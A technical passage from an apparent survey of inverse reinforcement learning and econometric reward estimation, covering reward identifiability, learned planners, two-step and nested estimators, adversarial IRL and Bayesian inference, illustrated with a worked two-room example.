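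They also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. It must specify, for example, that an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This is a conjecture with informal support. The whole argument also depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the reasonable explanation has the shortest description, although they would already have to know the answer to do so. The point about opposite rewards doesn't need the conjecture, and it is enough to show that an analyst can't use simplicity to determine whether an agent is pursuing something or avoiding it.

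Yet people infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree about what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because people can't get them from observation alone.

### Learning the planner with extra assumptions

Shah and colleagues tested whether modest assumptions are enough to learn a planner. They assume the demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. This assumption doesn't rule out the opposite reward, so they also assume either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the analyst knows the reward in some tasks.

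Their planner is a neural network whose structure imitates the standard step-by-step calculation of optimal values. If the rewards for some tasks are known, the analyst trains the network to predict behaviour from them, then holds it fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain behaviour in the other tasks. If no rewards are known, the analyst trains the network on simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

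The tests used 8,000 demonstrated policies in random 14-by-14 mazes and twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half of the twelve also chose their actions with Boltzmann noise. The table shows how much of the best possible reward an optimal planner earned using the inferred reward.

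| Method | Average over all twelve | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann-rational demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimality | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
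| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimality | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

Assuming optimality worked very badly when the demonstrator was noisy. Learning the planner was safer on average, but the network only approximates planning. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact calculation recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, compared with 86.9 per cent for the planner learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their averages favour learning more than this conclusion suggests, because the exact calculation failed so badly with some noisy demonstrators.

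Learning from scratch recovered almost nothing, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies. Yet this version best predicted the demonstrators' actions in new mazes. It correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started near optimality. It also earned the same 2.6 per cent for every kind of demonstrator, which suggests that nearly everything it learned went into the planner rather than the reward.

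### Learning the reward from labelled examples

An analyst who has examples of behaviour with known rewards can infer new rewards without modelling the planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on such examples to predict the reward directly from the behaviour. The behaviour can be an attempt at the task or just a gesture that shows what the person wants.

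They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the prediction converges to the average of the rewards that accompany the observed behaviour in the training distribution, so the mix of training agents acts as a prior. A policy that is optimal for this average reward earns the highest expected reward given the behaviour. Suppose half the training agents with the two-room record dislike moving and have a bonus of 0.16 for room 1, and the other half are inattentive and have a bonus of 0.45. The network predicts about 0.3, which is wrong for all of them.

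The researchers trained on 1,280 simulated robot-arm tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the demonstrations only showed it reaching towards the goal. On a scale where 0 means no progress from the starting distance and 1 means reaching the goal, policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true rewards and zero or less for standard imitation methods. For all twelve kinds of demonstrator in Shah and colleagues' mazes, a version of the method did at least as well as the planner learned from known rewards.

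The method needs many labels for difficult tasks. In another pick-and-place test, where the arm circled around a wrong position, the score was 0.78 with the full training set but 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere a policy might go, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that the policy learned to exploit. New demonstrators must also behave like those in the training data. The simulator supplied the labels in these experiments, but with human demonstrators, someone would have to know what the demonstrators wanted in thousands of situations. Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how to estimate the labels from ratings or other signals.

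### Using a known bias

An analyst who knows how a person departs from rationality can use those departures as evidence about the person's reward. According to Hong and colleagues, *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that knowing the type of irrationality can make reward inference more accurate than it would be with an optimal demonstrator. Skalse and Abate cite the same paper for its finding that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves.

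A bias that makes a person change their mind can help the analyst infer their reward. Suppose a person can have a snack at some time or a dinner two hours later. An agent that discounts by a factor of 0.9 per hour makes the same choice however far away the snack is. If it chooses dinner, the analyst learns only that dinner is worth at least 1.23 times as much as the snack.

Now suppose the analyst knows that the person divides the value of anything $d$ hours away by $1+d$, a form of hyperbolic discounting. Ten hours before the snack, the person plans to wait for dinner, which shows that dinner is worth at least 13/11 (about 1.18) times as much as the snack. When the snack arrives, the person eats it, which shows that dinner is worth at most three times as much. The inconsistency gives the analyst an upper limit, which the consistent agent's choice of dinner did not. But if the person ate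 the snack because they had just heard dinner was cancelled, the upper limit is unjustified.

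## Why behaviour is matched before the reward is inferred

A behavioural model, with or without biases, maps each reward to behaviour. In most of the methods described so far, the analyst uses demonstrations to choose a policy from the behaviour set, then identifies which rewards could have produced it. An analyst could instead find any reward that explains the demonstrations and then simplify it. The two approaches can give very different answers, and there is a general argument for matching behaviour first.

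### The argument

The argument has three premises.

1. **Demonstrations bear on the reward only through behaviour.** If $\pi_r$ is the policy that reward $r$ produces, the probability of a record is the probability of its starting state times $\prod_t \pi_r(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)$. The reward enters only through $\pi_r$.
2. **A policy outside the behaviour set has no reward in the family behind it.** The analyst must either enlarge the family or replace the policy with one that the family can produce.
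3. **All rewards behind one policy fit equally well.** They give every possible record the same probability, so more data of the same kind can't separate them.

The data can therefore favour one policy over another, but they cannot distinguish between rewards that produce the same policy. To choose between those rewards, the analyst needs a further assumption, such as a known payoff for one action or the limits that Lazzati and Metelli's centroid relies on.

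Cao and colleagues also separate estimating the policy from inverting it, and observe that the policy "gives us no direct information about the value function". When the reward family is restricted, projection comes between these two tasks.

The argument doesn't settle which measure of distance to use, or whether to project at all when the analyst could enlarge the family. Its first premise covers only records of states and actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a medical example in which a second dataset contains patients' outcomes. If those outcomes measure the reward, they are evidence about it that doesn't come from the doctors' choices.

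### What happens in the reverse order

The two-room agent stays with probability 0.8 in room 1 and 0.7 in room 2. Suppose the analyst wants a reward that depends only on the room, but starts with an unrestricted reward that explains the record exactly. Each choice of $v$, the pair of values for the two rooms, gives one such unrestricted reward. The analyst then chooses the room rewards with the smallest total squared difference from the four unrestricted rewards. Each room's reward is the average of the two unrestricted rewards in that room.

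With $v = (0,0)$, the rewards average −0.92 in room 1 and −0.78 in room 2, so room 1 looks worse by 0.14. With $v = (2,0)$, they average 0.18 and −1.68, so room 1 looks better by 1.86.

| Method | Room 1's reward minus room 2's | Probability of choosing room 1 next | Misfit (nats per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the reward with $v = (0,0)$ | −0.14 | 0.47 | 0.163 |
| Fit to the reward with $v = (2,0)$ | +1.86 | 0.84 | 0.298 |
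| Match behaviour first | +0.45 | 0.60 | 0.128 |

Both starting rewards reproduced the record perfectly, but both fitted rewards predict it worse than a reward of zero, which has a misfit of 0.149. In general, the fitted difference is $-0.14 + (v_1 - v_2)$, which can be any number. Which room the agent seems to prefer therefore depends on an arbitrary choice that the data can't inform.

Least squares compares the numbers in two reward tables, and shaping can change those numbers a great deal without changing behaviour. When the analyst matches behaviour first, $v$ does not enter the calculation, and the two starting rewards have the same projection because they have the same policy.

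Weighting each reward by how often the agent takes that action doesn't help, since the two differences are then 0.11 and 1.21. Matching behaviour first also depends on weights, and gives 0.22 instead of 0.45 if both rooms count equally. But the analyst can choose and defend those weights, because they express how much each room's predictions matter. The analyst can't defend one $v$ over another in the same way without knowing something about the reward.

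The analyst could also choose $v$ by the rule Cao and colleagues suggest, which makes the reward depend as little as possible on the action. This again gives a difference of 0.16, with a misfit of 0.137, so it still doesn't give the best prediction. However, if the agent really has a bonus of 0.16 for room 1 and a penalty for switching, then 0.16 is the correct difference between the rooms and 0.45 is wrong. Matching behaviour first finds the reward in the family that best predicts the record, but that reward needn't be the closest one to the truth if the family leaves out something the agent cares about.

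### When rewards can be fitted to rewards

That rule works only when its assumption about the agent gives the right $v$. Fitting in reward space is sound if the analyst has good grounds for a normalisation that fixes $v$ and the chosen features can represent the resulting reward exactly.

**The normalisation.** *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* covers a broad class of normalisations, in which the analyst fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state:

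$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) = g(s).$$

The weights $\mu$ and the averages $g$ must come from a source other than the recorded behaviour. Putting all the weight on one action gives the rule economists usually use, which treats that action's reward as known. Equal weights with $g = 0$ make the rewards in each state average zero. Under either choice, exactly one reward function is consistent with the policy.

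A convenient normalisation can be a bad one. If the analyst makes the rewards in each room average zero and then fits room rewards to them, the fitted difference between rooms is zero whatever the agent does. Kang says fixing one action's reward is "a normalization, not a restriction", because the model can still represent any preference between actions. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous". Both descriptions can be true, because a false assumption about that reward does not worsen the fit.

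*Reward Projection and Feature Rank*, part of the EconIRL software documentation, sets out the second condition, which concerns the features. In each state, the analyst subtracts the reference action's reward and features from those of the other actions. If some weights on the feature differences reproduce the reward differences exactly, and no feature is redundant, those weights are unique and least squares finds them however it weights the states. Otherwise, the answer depends on the state weights.

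If staying has zero reward in both rooms, the rewards for switching are −2.59 in room 1 and 0.35 in room 2, as before. A family with a single switching penalty can't represent both. Least squares gives a penalty of 1.12 if the rooms are weighted equally and 1.41 if they are weighted by the time the agent spends in each. If both rewards had been −1.12, every weighting would have given 1.12.

Even with the correct reward family, an analyst can infer the wrong reward by using the wrong $v$. A room-only reward with a difference of 1.54 between the rooms fits a record of 0.8 and 0.2 perfectly. But if the analyst starts from the log-policy reward, where $v = (0,0)$, the averages in the two rooms are equal and the fitted difference is zero. The rule that Cao and colleagues suggest recovers the difference of 1.54.

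EconIRL warns that a fit that is accurate for the agent's frequent choices may be poor in the states where a new environment would take the agent.

### Nested and two-step estimation

For economists, whether to match behaviour before inferring the reward was a practical question of computing time. John Rust's 1987 nested fixed point method, which he applied to the replacement of bus engines, uses two loops. The outer loop tries different reward weights. For each set of weights, the inner loop solves the agent's whole planning problem, and the analyst compares the resulting policy with the recorded behaviour.

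The inner loop takes a lot of computation. According to Rawat and Rust, the number of operations in each step of the usual fast solver is proportional to the cube of the number of states, so a step with 1,000 states takes around a billion operations. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of variables. A grid with 100 points for each of three variables has a million states.

In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid the inner loop. They estimate the policy first, directly from the record. Computing the value of a known policy requires only linear equations, because there is no best action to search for. If the reward is a weighted sum of $K$ features, the analyst solves $K+1$ linear systems once. These give $\hat R(s,a)$, the discounted feature totals that follow each action, and $\hat Q_\varepsilon(s,a)$, the expected entropy bonuses. At temperature 1,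 the model's choice probabilities are then

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\theta \cdot \hat R(s,a) + \hat Q_\varepsilon(s,a)\big),$$

and the analyst chooses the weights $\theta$ that make the observed choices most likely.

The second step therefore compares choices rather than rewards. The model agent makes its current choice according to $\theta$ and expects to behave like the real agent afterwards. But if the reward family is wrong, the model agent's policy $\pi_\theta$ need not belong to the behaviour set.

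This matters in the two rooms because the real agent tends to stay where it is. Being in room 1 rather than room 2 at the next step leads to 1.82 more discounted steps in room 1 and 0.20 less in entropy bonuses. If $\theta$ is the extra reward for room 1, the log-odds of choosing room 1 are $0.9\,(1.82\,\theta - 0.20)$. The best fit makes them equal to $\log(0.6/0.4)$, which gives $\theta = 0.36$. The nested method gives 0.45, because its model agent expects to follow its own policy in future.

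Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira showed in 2002 how to close this gap by repeating the two steps. After estimating the weights, the analyst computes the policy they imply, then estimates the weights again using that policy in place of the observed one. In the two rooms, the first round produces a policy that chooses room 1 with probability 0.6 from either room. Under that policy, being in room 1 has no lasting advantage, so the second round gives an estimate of 0.45. Aguirregabiria and Mira proved that whenever the repeated method converges, its estimate is the one the nested method gives for the same likelihood.

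| Method | Planning work | Precision if the family is correct | Estimate in the two rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | Full solution for every trial reward | Highest | 0.45 |
| Two-step | A few linear systems, solved once | Lower, because the estimated policy is noisy | 0.36 |
| Repeated two-step | Linear systems in every round | Same as nested in large samples | 0.45 |

With a correct family and unlimited data, all three methods find the same weights. The precision of the nested method also depends on a good model of the transitions. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 method by Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt that estimates the future terms directly from observed transitions. Adusumilli and Eckardt expect their method to be less precise than the nested method when the transition model is simple and correct, but more precise when that model has many parameters.

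Kang points out that the two-step method is still hard to use on large problems because it needs the transition probabilities. These are hard to estimate when there are many continuous variables, and errors in them accumulate over the simulated future.

### Precision with a flexible first step

The first step can use any good classifier trained to predict the action from the state. Flexible classifiers avoid strong assumptions about the policy, but their errors usually shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$, and those errors carry over to any quantity computed from the fitted policy.

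Van der Laan and colleagues correct for this by first computing the quantity of interest from the estimated policy and transitions, then adding a term, estimated from the data, that cancels the main effect of errors in both. The remaining error depends on squares and products of the original errors. If each original error is about 0.05, the remainder is on the order of 0.0025. Under their conditions, the final error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the analyst can calculate valid confidence intervals, and no other well-behaved estimator is more precise in large samples.

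The correction requires estimating extra functions, and every action must have at least some minimum probability. It also can't replace a missing assumption about the reward, so where the feasible rewards disagree, the confidence interval is only as reliable as the normalisation used to choose among them.

Belomestny and colleagues study how errors in the estimated policy affect the inferred reward. From the rewards that would produce the estimated policy, they choose the one with the smallest average square, weighting each action by how often the agent takes it. In the two rooms, this reward is 0.33 for staying in room 1, −0.89 for leaving it, 0.18 for staying in room 2, and −0.84 for leaving it. They prove that computing this reward exactly doesn't greatly magnify the error in the policy. The bound on the squared error in the reward is the bound on the policy's KL divergence multiplied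 by the squared temperature and a factor that depends on the smallest action probability.

Learning the policy can still take a lot of data. If the agent's Q-function changes at a limited rate as the state varies, the squared error falls roughly as $n^{-2/3}$ with one state variable and $n^{-1/6}$ with ten. A hundred times as much data then divides the error by about 22 with one variable, but by only about 2 with ten. Belomestny and colleagues prove that no method can do much better, even if the analyst already knows $v$, so the slow rate comes from learning the behaviour rather than from choosing a reward that explains it.

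### The order of reasoning and the order of computation

One objection is that most algorithms don't match behaviour in a separate first step. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual procedure as a loop that updates the reward and then improves the policy under it. The nested method also starts from a trial reward.

But the argument concerns what the evidence can support, not the sequence of calculations. If $\ell(\pi)$ is the log-likelihood of the record under policy $\pi$, and $f$ is the map from rewards to policies, then

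$$\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \ell\big(f(r)\big) = \max_{\pi \in \mathcal{B}} \ell(\pi).$$

Searching the reward family amounts to searching the set of behaviours it can produce, with each reward standing for the policy it produces. Every reward that produces the best policy is an equally good solution, and the one the algorithm returns may depend on where the search started.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves a stronger result for unrestricted rewards. Suppose the analyst chooses rewards and values together to maximise the likelihood, subject to the soft value equation and a normalisation. The analyst can solve this joint problem exactly by estimating the policy and then solving one linear equation for the reward. To change the normalisation later, the analyst can keep the estimated policy and solve only the linear equation again.

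Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, seems to be a harder case because it is designed to learn a transferable reward directly. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from a learner's. The classifier's score has the form $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$, where $g$ is meant to capture the reward and $h$ the shaping.

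Kang analyses this method under ideal conditions in a deterministic environment. When the learner matches the demonstrator perfectly, the score equals $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, so the classifier has recovered only the policy. Splitting the score into a reward and a shaping term requires further assumptions, including that the reward depends only on the state and that the possible transitions link the states closely enough.

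Those assumptions can be worth making. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy trained only to imitate failed completely, while a robot trained on the inferred reward learned to crawl.

The equation above has two practical exceptions. First, some algorithms stop improving the policy before it is optimal for the current reward. The policy they return may then match the record even though the reward they return would produce a different policy, so the analyst should solve for the policy that reward produces before judging the fit. Second, many methods subtract a penalty on the reward from the likelihood, which can change the policy they select. In the two-room example, subtracting 0.1 times the squared difference between the room rewards from the average log-likelihood lowers the estimate from 0.45 to 0.22.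 This effect doesn't fade with more data unless the analyst reduces the penalty.

### Bayesian inference

A Bayesian analyst doesn't select a single policy or a single reward, but keeps a probability distribution over rewards. Given a record $D$, that distribution splits into two factors:

$$p(r \mid D) = p(\pi_r \mid D)\; p(r \mid \pi_r).$$

The data change only the first factor, since they never alter the relative odds of rewards behind the same policy.

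Some rules for choosing a reward implicitly assume a prior over rewards. Rawat and Rust report that Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's margin method picks the most probable reward under a prior that favours sparse rewards.

If no reward in the family produces the observed behaviour, the distribution concentrates on the rewards behind the nearest behaviour. To see why, compare two sets of weights, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, and let $D_\theta$ and $D_{\theta'}$ be their KL divergences from the real agent per step. After $n$ steps,

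$$\log \frac{p(\theta \mid D)}{p(\theta' \mid D)} \approx \log \frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta')} + n\,\big(D_{\theta'} - D_\theta\big).$$

The first term on the right is fixed, while the second grows as the record gets longer. The data therefore eventually outweigh any prior that doesn't rule out the nearest behaviour.

For room-only rewards, the divergence is 0.128 nats per step at a difference of 0.45 and 0.163 at −0.14. A typical record of 100 steps is therefore about 30 times as likely under 0.45 as under −0.14. After 1,000 steps the ratio is more than 700 trillion to 1, although neither reward produces the agent's behaviour.

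The distribution can therefore be narrow and wrong. With a flat prior on the difference between the rooms and 10,000 steps, the distribution centres on 0.45 with a standard deviation of about 0.023. If the agent has a bonus of 0.16 and a switching penalty, the true difference is more than twelve standard deviations away.

The distribution is too narrow even as a measure of uncertainty about the best-fitting difference. Under a room-only reward, each choice of the next room is independent of the last, but the real agent's choices are correlated because it tends to stay in the same room. Across repeated records of 10,000 steps, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 0.039. A Bayesian analyst needs to check for misfit separately, because the width of the distribution doesn't reveal it.

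### Prior knowledge and short records

The strongest reason to think about rewards early is that the analyst may already know something about them. When the record is short, this knowledge should affect which behaviour the analyst selects. Suppose the agent is an animal and room 2 contains food. Earlier work suggests that such animals value room 2 about 0.5 more than room 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The animal chooses room 1 in six of ten steps.

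The ten-step record alone gives a difference of +0.45, but it is weak evidence. Combining it with the prior gives a most probable difference of about −0.35, at which the animal chooses room 1 with probability 0.42. If the animal had chosen room 1 in 6,000 of 10,000 steps, the most probable difference would be about +0.45.

Matching behaviour first is compatible with using a prior over rewards. Demonstrations provide evidence about the reward through behaviour, but they need not be the only evidence. Since each reward has a corresponding policy, a prior over rewards is also a prior over policies. When there is too little demonstration data to determine the policy well, ignoring sound prior knowledge until after choosing a policy would waste it.

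*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles short records without a full Bayesian calculation. It estimates the policy with a margin of error, keeps every reward that fits at least one policy within that margin, and chooses among those rewards using assumptions about their structure, such as sparsity. With few data, these assumptions affect the choice of both the policy and the reward. As the record grows and the margin shrinks, they lose their influence over the policy but still determine the choice among the rewards that fit it.
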